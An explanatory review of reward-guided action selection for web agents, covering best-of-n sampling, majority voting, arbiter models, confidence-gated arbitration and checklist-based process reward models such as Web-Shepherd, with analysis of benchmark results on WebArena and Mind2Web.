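# Reward-Guided Action Selection for Web Agents

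## Web agents and the case for checking each action before it is taken

A web agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by operating a web browser one action at a time. Such agents search shops, fill in forms, edit code repositories and answer questions about a user's past orders. Some of their mistakes are hard to undo. Reward-guided action selection is a way to make web agents more reliable without retraining them. At each step, the agent proposes several possible actions, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the browser executes only the one with the highest score. In a related technique, the reward model critiques the agent's proposed action, and the agent revises it before the browser executes it.

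### The agent's loop

The agent starts with an instruction and a web page. It reads the page, issues one browser action, receives the resulting page, and repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The model that proposes the actions is called the policy, and the sequence of pages and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

Much of the research uses *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an environment built from working copies of common kinds of website. The policy can read a page as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text listing of the page's elements. Each entry in the tree starts with an identifier, followed by the element's role (such as link), text and properties. If the "Add to Cart" button has the number 1582, the policy presses it by writing "click" and that number, so choosing an element means picking from a numbered list.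 The policy can also hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go back or forward, and visit a web address.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, which *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) defines as a tuple (S, A, O, T, R). S is the set of website states, A the set of browser actions and O the set of observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. At step t the policy sees an observation o_t and picks an action a_t to maximise the expected reward over the trajectory. The process is partially observable because o_t reveals only part of the true state s_t. For example, a product page does not show the shop's database or the contents of an unopened menu.

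### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs T actions and the policy gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and none can be undone, the chance of finishing the task is p^T. A step accuracy of 0.95 then gives about 60% success over 10 steps and 36% over 20. Raising p to 0.97 gives about 74% over 10 steps, so a two-point gain in step accuracy raises task success by about fourteen points. This effect is the main reason to use extra computation on individual actions.

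In practice, agents fail more often on longer tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on live websites and sorted the tasks by how many steps a person needed. The average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points between tasks of up to five steps and tasks of six to ten, and by another 15.4 points for tasks of eleven or more. Some of that drop is probably because long tasks are harder in other ways.

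The formula should not be taken literally, because both of its assumptions fail. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on recorded web tasks averaging 7.3 actions. The model with the best step accuracy got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of whole tasks right. If errors were independent, the expected whole-task figure would be under 1% (0.52 to the power 7.3). Errors probably cluster, with some tasks easy throughout and others going wrong at several steps. Short tasks also raise the overall success rate.

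Errors also cluster within a single attempt. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, found that failed attempts by one small agent ran 2.8 times as long as its successful ones, with far more repeated actions. In many of the failed attempts, the agent got stuck in a loop, from which it could still recover until its step budget ran out. In others, it took a wrong turn, kept acting plausibly, and declared the task done.

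Stronger models fail in similar ways. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 102 failed attempts by GPT 5.5. In 32 of them, the main cause was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. Another 13 ended with a premature answer, and 8 with an incomplete form or edit. A check before execution looks well suited to catching premature answers, since giving the final answer is itself an action that a reward model can reject. Scrolling loops are harder to catch because no single scroll is wrong, so the reward model needs the recent history to detect the pattern.

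### Judging an attempt or judging a step

An outcome reward model rates a finished attempt, while a process reward model rates a single step within an attempt. Developers can train either kind, or they can use a prompted judge, which is a general language model asked to give the ratings without special training.

Outcome reward models work well for selecting among solutions in mathematics. A language model writes eight solutions, the reward model scores them all, and the seven rejected ones waste only computation. Kim and colleagues explain why this fails on the web, where an agent that makes eight attempts at booking a plane ticket may have bought eight tickets and cannot get a refund for seven of them. An outcome reward model can score an attempt only after it is over, when the purchase has already gone through, so the selection has to happen earlier, between proposed actions.

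Kim and colleagues' argument against using outcome reward models for selection at run time holds for actions with lasting effects, such as paying, posting and deleting. They go a little too far in ruling it out for all web navigation. An agent can look up the date of a past order eight times without harming anyone. Researchers can also reset WebArena's sites after each attempt, so retrying works on the benchmark even for tasks where it would be unacceptable on a real site.

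A second reason to judge each step is that scores for individual actions can show where a twenty-step attempt went wrong, which a single verdict at the end cannot. Judging steps is harder, however, because a process reward model has to assess an action before the resulting page exists. As Wei and colleagues point out, a step can look reasonable on its own while already leading away from the user's goal.

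### The basic selection algorithm

Best-of-n action selection means sampling n candidate actions at a step and executing the one judged best:

```
page = start page;  history = empty
repeat until the policy stops or the step limit is reached:
    candidates = n actions sampled from policy(instruction, history, page)
    for each action a in candidates:
        score[a] = reward_model(instruction, history, page, a)
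    best = the candidate with the highest score
    add (page, best) to history
    page = browser.execute(best)
```

Only the last line acts on the website. The other n − 1 candidates are never executed, so the method is safe to use where repeated attempts are not. With n = 1, the method is the same as an ordinary agent. Kim and colleagues use n = 5, so a ten-step task requires 50 proposals and 50 scores, compared with 10 proposals for an ordinary agent.

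Selection can fail because none of the candidate actions is right or because the reward model scores a wrong one highest. Step accuracy is the product of coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is right, and selection accuracy, the probability of choosing a right candidate when there is one. Reaching a step accuracy of 0.97 leaves little room for error in either. For example, coverage of 0.99 and selection accuracy of 0.98 would be just enough. The algorithm also looks only one action ahead, while tree search explores several steps before choosing an action.

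### Where the method came from

The idea of sampling several answers and letting a trained model choose comes from work on mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a reward model on human labels for individual solution steps. For web agents, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, started with a prompted model that judged whether an attempt had succeeded. After a failure, the agent tried again with the judge's feedback. In May 2025 Kim and colleagues presented Web-Shepherd, which they describe as the first process reward model for web navigation. Whether it was the first depends on how narrowly the field is defined, because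 a month earlier *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) had described a process reward model for agents that operate graphical interfaces. That model was tested mostly on Android, but on Mind2Web's recorded web tasks it raised the share of correct steps from 47.1% to 49.2%.

### The test sets

Most results in this field are success rates, meaning the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent completes. Five test sets recur.

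| Test set | Tasks | Where the agent acts | What decides the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted copies of websites | Mostly programs that check the answer or the site's state |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | The same sites | Corrected versions of those programs |
| WebArena-Verified | 812 | The same sites | Audited, deterministic programs |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live websites | A language model, or people |
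| Mind2Web | 2,350 | Recorded pages from 137 websites | Match with a recorded human action |

WebArena covers shopping, a discussion forum, GitLab (a site for collaborative software development) and an online store's management pages, along with tools such as a map. It grades tasks by their results, so any route to the goal counts. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. By March 2026 the top entry on a public leaderboard, Steel.dev's *WebArena*, scored 71.6%. Web navigation is still not close to solved. On *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, the best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37.0%.

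WebArena-Lite takes fewer resources to run. Kim and colleagues tested action selection on it, as did Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*. Its small size limits the precision of their results. One task is worth 0.6 points, and for an agent that succeeds about 35% of the time, the 95% margin of error on a single run is about seven points either way.

The checkers also make errors. Gan and colleagues reviewed the GPT 5.5 attempts that the automatic checker had marked as failures under four settings, and found that 9 to 14 attempts per setting had actually succeeded, or 5.45 to 8.49 points. Such errors can also distort comparisons between methods. In one comparison, the checker measured a gap of eight tasks, which fell to six after human review. Because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, their audit does not measure how often the checker passed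 attempts it should have failed.

WebArena-Verified is a revision of WebArena meant to score agents more accurately. According to the paper that introduced it, *WebArena Verified*, the developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced loose text matching with comparisons designed for dates, amounts and similar types. These changes cut false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. According to the documentation of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the revision also removes a false positive: on some tasks that asked for data, the original checker passed any agent that reached the right page, even if it never retrieved the data. Scores on the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Some evaluations also omit tasks, such as *Web$hell* (2026), which covers 789 because the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

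Online-Mind2Web gives up this control for realism. Xue and colleagues built it partly because they doubted published success rates near 90% on an older live benchmark, where a simple agent that did little more than search Google could solve 51% of a sample of tasks. On their own tasks, human graders gave OpenAI's Operator a success rate of 61.3%, and four of the six agents scored about 30%. Human grading is slow, so they also developed an automatic judge that lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge agreed with people 85.7% of the time. Live sites also change. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

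### Step accuracy on recorded data and success in a live browser

Unlike the other four, Mind2Web shows the model a recorded page along with the correct history up to that point. The model scores only if it picks an accepted element and the right operation, and its choice doesn't affect the next page. This makes testing easy and repeatable, but the score understates the model's ability by counting different but equally valid actions as wrong, and overstates it because the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

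Tests on recorded tasks can greatly understate how often an agent completes whole tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats success on recorded tasks as a lower bound on real success, and cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it live. Live testing can also change how models rank. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), GPT-4 had much worse step accuracy on recorded data than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on this kind of task, yet it completed 4.4 percentage points more of the tasks on live websites. Plausibly, the smaller model had learned to reproduce the recorded paths, while GPT-4 more often found other paths that worked.

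*GUI-Libra* (2026) proves a theorem that relates live success to the score on recorded steps, assuming that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action. The relationship weakens when a policy reaches pages missing from the recordings, and when many actions are valid but the data credits only one. Both conditions are common on the web, and they also affect tests of reward models. A model that reliably picks out the recorded action may still reject a good alternative, or misjudge a page that an agent reached only by making a mistake.

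## Sampling candidate actions and choosing by vote

Best-of-n action selection can only execute an action that the policy has proposed. Because the policy is a single model reading a single page, getting several different, usable proposals from it takes some work. The selection method that takes the least compute is a vote, which counts how often each action was proposed and needs no reward model. A trained reward model is therefore worth using only if it chooses better actions than the vote does.

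### Getting different actions from one policy

A language model writes an action one token at a time. It computes a raw score z_i for each possible next token i, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / h) / Σ_j exp(z_j / h)

Here h is the temperature. As h approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, which gives the greedy action. Suppose the policy must name one of two buttons, and one button's score is 2 higher than the other's. The sampler picks the higher-scoring button 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. High temperatures also make nonsensical output more likely, so agents usually combine them with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a fixed total.

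Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to vary an agent's actions because it varies individual tokens. Ten samples can easily contain ten different explanations for clicking the same button. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a sample drawn at high temperature may differ in wording but still parse into the same action, or may not be a valid action at all.

### Three ways to build the candidate list

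Kim and colleagues draw 20 outputs from the policy at each step, using nucleus sampling at temperature 1.0, and pass the five most frequent distinct actions to the reward model. Over a ten-step task, this takes 200 samples to produce 50 scored candidates. If two actions get the same reward, the agent executes the one that was sampled more often. Because frequency determines which actions are scored, a correct action that appears only once in 20 samples may never reach the reward model.

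Lee and colleagues need to know when two samples mean the same thing before they can count votes. Clicks are easy to compare because each specifies a numbered element. Typed text and final answers are harder, since "N/A" and "Not found" are the same answer in different words. A separate language model call groups such actions, but only when they are of the same type and act on the same element. The model is prompted to keep actions separate when in doubt.

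The evidence that this merging helps is weaker than Lee and colleagues suggest. They tested it on GoBrowse, a set of 341 fairly short and easy web tasks. Without merging, success fell from 83.3% with one sample per step to 80.1% with 32. With eight samples, merging raised success from 83.3% to 84.5%, a difference of about four tasks. With 16 samples, merging added 0.3 points, and success was still lower than with a single sample. Going from one sample to eight merged samples raised success on forum tasks by ten points but lowered it on shopping and GitLab tasks.

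The agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which also searches several steps ahead, asks GPT-4o for an action three times at temperature 0.7, using a different prompt each time. The prompts can differ in how much history they include, whether they show examples from past attempts, and how they phrase the goal. The agent removes impossible options in advance, so "go back" is available only when there is an earlier page. It then checks each proposal against the accessibility tree for problems such as disabled buttons and read-only fields, and tests web addresses in a spare tab. If a proposal fails, the policy gets an error message and up to five tries to produce a valid one.

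When two proposals are equivalent, Dihan and colleagues add their rewards. Two equivalent actions scored 0.4 each become one action with 0.8, which beats a rival scored 0.5. The total equals the number of proposals times their average score, so the reward also acts as a vote. An action proposed twice can win with an average score just over half that of a rival proposed once. This makes sense if repeated proposals are more likely to be right, but it does harm on pages where the policy keeps making the same mistake.

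Dihan and colleagues added these parts one by one and tested the agent on 155 WebArena-Lite tasks. The plain agent completed 74 tasks. Removing impossible options raised the total to 76, and validating proposals raised it to 83. Generating several candidates instead of one nearly tripled the number of actions generated, and the total fell to 82. Merging then raised it to 84, and prompt variation to 85. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. The only sizeable gain came from validation, which rejects broken actions and also helps an agent that proposes only one action per step.

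### Coverage

Let p be the probability that a single sample at a given page is right. If the samples are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3 on every page, five samples give coverage of 83% and twenty give 99.9%. But p differs from page to page, so putting the policy's average p into the formula overestimates coverage. The table compares two policies that are both right 30% of the time on average. One is right 30% of the time on every page, while the other is right 55% of the time on half the pages and 5% on the other half.

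| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.3 on every page | Coverage, p = 0.55 on half and 0.05 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 82% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that evaluating 1 − (1 − p)^n at the average p always gives an upper bound on coverage. This is because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, so its average over easy and hard pages is never smaller than its value at the average p. Coverage reaches the bound only if every page is equally hard. If the policy never finds the right action on some share of pages, coverage can never exceed the remaining share, however many samples the policy draws.

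The samples are correlated in that a miss on a page is evidence that the page is hard, and so that the next sample will miss too. Bay and Yearick measure this as ρ = Var(p) / (s(1 − s)), where s is the average of p. In the mixed example above, ρ is 0.30. On two mathematics benchmarks with Llama 3 models, they found values from 0.41 to 0.61, so difficulty varied more among these real problems than in the example. After accounting for a problem's difficulty, they found almost no dependence between repeated samples (0.0007).

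Repeated samples from one prompt behave like independent draws, but p is tiny on the hard pages. Bay and Yearick show that for a standard family of difficulty distributions, the share of misses after n samples shrinks only as n^(−α), where α is small if many problems are very hard. With α = 0.5, halving the misses takes four times as many samples. Effort may be better spent on a better policy or better information in the prompt, which raise p where it is low.

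More samples still help up to a point. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) studied phone agents and traced part of the problem to policies that concentrate on too few actions. Coverage was still rising at 16 samples per step. Step accuracy rose almost in parallel with coverage when the selector received an image of each action's predicted next screen. When the predicted screens were described in text instead, the extra candidates became hard to tell apart and the gain shrank.

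### From coverage to step accuracy

Step accuracy is the product of coverage and selection accuracy. This holds whether or not the samples are independent, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same product for search agents that choose among finished attempts.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open models. A right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, and the most frequent answer was right in 78.4%. Voting's selection accuracy, the share of cases with a right answer available in which it chose one, was therefore about 89%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have fixed fewer than half of the errors. Keeping only the five most frequent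 answers reduced coverage only slightly, which mildly supports Kim and colleagues' filter, though web actions may be distributed differently from numerical answers.

Increasing n raises coverage, but it also adds wrong candidates that an imperfect scorer may choose, so the product of coverage and selection accuracy can stop rising before coverage does.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, the agent executes the action a with the largest vote share, p(a) = n(a)/N, where n(a) is the number of the N samples that propose a.

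The benefit of voting depends on whether the policy's most common action is right. If a page has two plausible actions and the policy proposes the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 is right only 17% of the time. Coverage with five samples (the chance that at least one is right) is 92%, so the right action is nearly always available, but adding votes makes the agent less likely to take it. If the policy instead proposes the right action 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five samples and 83% with 21.

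A benchmark mixes both kinds of page, so adding votes can change its overall accuracy in almost any way. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs cases that all have a single-vote accuracy of 75%, but in which extra votes raise accuracy, lower it, leave it unchanged, or first lower it and later raise it. Bay and Yearick show that, with enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. That share was 45% for a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems. Voting reached this level by about 64 samples, while coverage climbed to 88%.

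Lee and colleagues tested this on web tasks. Their policy was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which read cleaned HTML and chose among eight kinds of action. They averaged results over three runs of WebArena-Lite. They ran Online-Mind2Web once because of its cost, with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge. Token counts are averages per task and include everything the models read and wrote.

| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
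|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, taking ten votes per step raised the success rate by 4.4 points, or about seven tasks, but used almost ten times as many tokens. Doubling to twenty votes brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell with each increase in votes. With 300 tasks, the differences between successive vote counts could be due to chance, but the total fall of 7.5 points probably isn't.

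Lee and colleagues think the votes on Online-Mind2Web split between actions that mean the same thing but look different. They merged equivalent actions before counting, so such a split could come only from duplicates that the merging missed. Pages where the policy's most likely action is wrong would produce the same decline. Tasks there average 17.4 steps, so if steps were independent, a drop in step accuracy from about 92% to 90% would account for the whole decline. Lee and colleagues do not report step accuracy, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

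### Asking an arbiter

An arbiter is an extra model call that reads the candidates and picks one. *GTA1* (2025) had already used an arbiter for agents that work from screenshots, and it could be the same model that proposed the actions. Lee and colleagues also used the policy's own model as the arbiter. They gave it the task, the previous actions, the page and one representative of each group of equivalent candidates, and told it to pick the action that makes the most progress, targets a relevant element and does not repeat something that failed. They also tried taking a vote among several arbiters. All the runs below use five candidates per step.

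| Selection rule | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 1 arbiter | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 arbiters | 44.2% | 645,000 | 26.3% | 1.4 million |
| 10 arbiters | 44.6% | 899,000 | 30.7% | 2.1 million |
| 20 arbiters | 42.0% | 1.4 million | 29.3% | 2.8 million |

A single arbiter made little difference on WebArena-Lite but helped a lot on Online-Mind2Web, where it took the method from below the one-sample agent to about five points above it. Success did not consistently rise or fall as more arbiters were added. In a larger grid on WebArena-Lite, with 3 to 20 candidates and 1 to 20 arbiters, success ranged from 41.2% to 45.7%, and the best number of arbiters changed with the number of candidates.

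Lee and colleagues then examined when the arbiter hurts performance. They searched 495 attempts from their arbiter runs for steps where the vote was nearly unanimous but the arbiter chose something else. Attempts with no such override succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those with at least one. The rate was 36.6% with exactly one override and 29.6% with two or more. In one attempt to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop, nine of ten candidates were to scroll down, where the category was. The arbiter clicked "Pantry Staples" instead, and the attempt failed. When the agent followed the vote on the same task, it succeeded.

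The gap of 11.9 points probably overstates the harm from overrides. Longer attempts have more chances for an override and are also more likely to fail for other reasons, so overrides and failure would be somewhat correlated even if overrides did nothing. The significance test (p = 0.026) also treats the 495 attempts as independent, although they are three attempts at each of 165 tasks. A direct comparison of the arbiter and the vote is more convincing. The arbiter's success rate was 4.4 points below the vote's on tasks where the candidates mostly agreed, and 4 to 6 points above it on tasks with more disagreement.

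There is no count of how often the arbiter was right to overrule the vote. Ma and Zhang report such a count for mathematics. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression, so the gain in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. Having the same model answer eight more times rarely overturned the original vote in either direction. When the model wrote eight programs and at least six agreed on a different answer, there were 2.6 rescues per 100 questions and no regressions. The programs may have helped because running code adds something that the model's reasoning lacked, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

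Ma and Zhang also used a different model to do the overruling. A more accurate second model improved a weaker model's answers, but no combination clearly beat the more accurate model alone. Tests of a strong judge guiding a weak web policy should include the same comparison, because the judge might do better acting alone as the policy.

### Calling the arbiter only when the votes are split

If the arbiter helps on contested steps and hurts on settled ones, the obvious remedy is to call it only when the candidates disagree. Lee and colleagues call their version Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling, or CATTS. It measures disagreement in one of two ways, both computed from the vote shares p(a):

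- entropy: H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)
- margin: Δ = p(most frequent action) − p(second most frequent action)

The uncertainty U is either H or 1 − Δ. If U is at or below a threshold τ, the agent executes the most frequent action. Otherwise, it calls the arbiter. For a vote of nine to one, H is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms) and 1 − Δ is 0.2. Both are below a threshold of 0.5, so with that threshold the agent in the grocery shop would have scrolled down.

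The two measures can disagree, as the possible splits of five votes show.

| Votes | H | Δ | 1 − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the entropy rule accepts the winner of a 3–2 vote and calls the arbiter for a 3–1–1 vote. The margin rule does the opposite, because it depends on how close the runner-up is, while entropy depends on how many options receive votes.

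With five candidates per step, the best margin rule reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite using 405,000 tokens per task, and the best entropy rule reached 45.5% using 409,000. On Online-Mind2Web, the entropy rule did better, reaching 32.0% with 922,000 tokens, while the margin rule reached 30.0% with 906,000. Lee and colleagues' headline gain of 11.8 points is the entropy rule's improvement over majority voting with five votes, which did worse than taking a single sample per step. Compared with a single sample, the entropy rule gained 9.4 points and used about five and a half times as many tokens.

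The token savings are modest, and skipping arbiter calls does not fully explain them. Majority voting makes no arbiter calls, yet it used 460,000 tokens on WebArena-Lite, more than either the gated rule or a permanent arbiter. All three draw five samples at every step, so the most likely explanation is that the arbiter's choices led to shorter attempts.

### How much of the gain is real

Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same tasks on which they report the results. They tried seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and highlighted the best, which scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite. With the same margin rule and five candidates, the average over all seven thresholds is 45.6%. The full sweep covers both rules and 3, 5, 10 and 20 candidates, and its 56 results average 44.9%.

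The 56 results also look like single runs, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, and averages of three runs usually would not. The results range from 40.6% to 47.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If every setting were equally good, we would expect the highest of 56 such results to be about 48%.

Two of the results in the threshold sweep differ only by chance. With five votes, 1 − Δ can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 send exactly the same steps to the arbiter, as long as all five samples are valid. Their success rates are nevertheless 45.5% and 47.9%, a difference of four tasks in favor of the headline setting.

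The average is more reliable than the peak because it pools many runs. Majority voting averaged 42.5% over the same four numbers of candidates, and a single permanent arbiter averaged about 43.3%. Gating thus seems to add around 2.4 points over voting and 1.7 over always using the arbiter, or about four and three tasks respectively. The benefit is small, but gating adds almost no work for an agent that already samples several candidates.

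The gains on Online-Mind2Web are larger, but the evidence is weaker. Each figure comes from one run, and Lee and colleagues do not say how often their judge model agrees with people on this benchmark. The voting figures and the 27.4% for a single arbiter do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so those runs probably left some tasks out. The gated rule's lead over plain voting is too big to put down to chance, but its 4.6-point lead over a permanent arbiter could be due to chance.

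A developer with a new website has to pick a threshold without knowing which is best. Lee and colleagues simulated this 200 times by choosing the threshold on a random 10% of tasks and then scoring it on the whole benchmark. With ten candidate actions on WebArena-Lite, the chosen threshold scored about one point below the best. They conclude that a little calibration data is enough. But a threshold picked at random from the seven would have scored only 1.7 points below the best with the entropy rule and 1.3 with the margin rule, so calibrating on 16 tasks gained less than a point, and their default of 0.5 is as good a choice as any.

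They also report that separate thresholds for each website beat the best single threshold by up to 2.1 points on WebArena-Lite. In that test they chose the thresholds on half of the tasks but scored them on all the tasks, so some of the advantage must come from fitting noise in the half used to choose them.

### Other models and cheaper signals

Lee and colleagues repeated the WebArena-Lite test with two newer policies, using five candidates per step. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, voting scored 42.2%, a permanent arbiter 43.2%, and the margin rule 44.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 43.2% at 0.8. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, voting scored 34.5%, the same as a single sample, but used five times the tokens. The arbiter scored 35.8% and the margin rule between 38.8% and 40.6%, depending on the threshold. The methods rank in the same order for all three policies, which is better evidence for gating than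 any single figure, though the gain over voting varies from one or two points to six. GoBrowse leaves less room for improvement because voting with ten candidates already scored 88.0% there. The margin rule scored 90.4% with 23% fewer tokens.

Another way to measure confidence is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Lee and colleagues tested one such method, DeepConf, which discards or down-weights samples the model wrote with low confidence. Its best score on WebArena-Lite was 43.8%, barely above voting. On Online-Mind2Web, its scores ranged from 18.3% to 24.7%, below a single arbiter. DeepConf also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide, whereas vote shares are available for any model that can be sampled.

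CATTS misses the largest saving in compute because it samples every candidate before deciding whether to call the arbiter. When Lee and colleagues drew ten candidates per step on WebArena-Lite, all ten agreed on about 40% of the steps. On those steps, most of the samples were unnecessary and a reward model would have had nothing to choose between. An agent could instead draw two or three candidates and draw more only if those differ, which would cut sampling by more than half on steps where the candidates agree.

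## Scoring actions against a checklist of subgoals

A vote can only reflect what the policy already prefers, so when the policy's most common action is wrong, picking a better candidate requires information from another source. A trained reward model gets that information from examples of right and wrong actions. Before the task starts, Web-Shepherd, the process reward model that Chae, Kim and colleagues built, writes a short checklist of subgoals. At each step, it estimates how much of each subgoal would be complete if the agent took a given candidate action. The action's score is the average of these estimates.

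Kim and colleagues developed Web-Shepherd partly to reduce cost. They estimate that a tree search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. Web-Shepherd's two models are much smaller, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Recording the right actions

Kim and colleagues started from the websites in Mind2Web and dropped those that blocked automated browsers, which left 50. Annotators with three hours of training wrote 20 tasks for each site: 5 easy, 10 medium and 5 hard. They then carried out the tasks in a recording tool and wrote a program to check each result. Project managers reviewed everything and discarded 15% of it. The final set has 851 tasks: 244 easy, 426 medium and 181 hard. The median task took about 5 actions at the easy level, 9 at medium and 20 at hard.

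The annotators' 9,473 recorded actions serve as the correct answers. Web agents usually write a short explanation, or "thought", before each action, but the annotators did not. Kim and colleagues therefore used Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, to generate the missing thoughts from the page, the chosen action and a screenshot of what happened next.

That last input could cause a problem because the thoughts behind the right actions come from a model that had access to each action's outcome, while the policies that proposed the wrong actions had no such access. A reward model trained on this data could learn to recognise hindsight instead of good actions. This shortcut would be useless in live selection, where one policy generates all the candidates' thoughts before any outcome is available.

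### Collecting wrong actions

For each right action, Kim and colleagues sampled alternatives from Qwen-2.5-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, and a 3-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on the annotators' attempts. They kept up to five alternatives per step.

An alternative is not wrong just because it differs from what the annotator did. Clicking on a search box before typing in it works as well as typing straight away. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove such cases:

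| Annotator's action | When an alternative counts as wrong |
|---|---|
| Scroll, open an address, or send the user a message | It is a different type of action (GPT-4o also checks whether messages are correct) |
| Click | It targets a different element and does not have an equivalent effect |
| Click or type | It targets a different element or enters unrelated text, but a mere change of order is fine |
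| Drag and drop | It is anything other than a drag, a scroll or a hover |

Under the rule for scrolling, if the annotator scrolled down to find a link, clicking a menu entry that leads to the same page counts as wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules label some valid actions as wrong. The rejected actions also include more clicks and fewer scrolls, proportionally, than the correct ones, so a model could learn that scrolling is usually correct. However, one error that Kim and colleagues describe in live use is a scroll that was scored too low.

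This process produced 30,960 rejected actions, or 3.3 for each correct one. The abstract gives a figure of 40,000 preference pairs, but that matches the total number of labelled actions (40,433). Pairing each rejected action with the corresponding correct action gives about 31,000 pairs.

### Writing the checklist

One of the recorded tasks is to find the warranty period for a particular MacBook Pro on an electronics shop's website. Its checklist has three items: search for the product, open the product page, and find the warranty information. GPT-4o wrote the checklists from the instruction and the annotator's recorded actions, after writing a short analysis of the task. Easy tasks typically have three or four items, and harder ones four or five.

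The checklist items are deliberately coarse. Applying two filters counts as one subgoal, "filtering", so an agent can apply them in either order or find another way to narrow the list. But coarse items give little guidance on which small step to take next. A hard task with 20 actions and five subgoals has about four actions per subgoal, and all but the last may get the same "In Progress" rating.

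The 851 checklists were too few to train on, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write more, first for 1,000 instructions from Mind2Web's training set and then for new instructions modelled on existing ones. This brought the total to 3,600, with more than three quarters for tasks outside the annotated set.

In use, Web-Shepherd has less information than GPT-4o had. It writes the checklist from only the instruction and the starting page's address, so it has to guess what the site offers and sometimes lists a filter that the site does not have. Dihan and colleagues adopted checklist scoring for WebOperator but also gave the checklist writer the contents of the first page. This should prevent some wrong guesses, though many features appear only on later pages.

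*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) criticises checklists as brittle templates that fail when a page's layout or meaning changes. This is only partly fair to Web-Shepherd, whose subgoals mostly do not mention layout and whose verdicts come from reading the current page. The criticism applies better to the plan itself, because Web-Shepherd fixes it before the agent has seen the site, and an agent that finds a shorter route may score badly for taking it. On a broader benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, their model, which compares actions without a fixed checklist, beat Web-Shepherd in all four environments.

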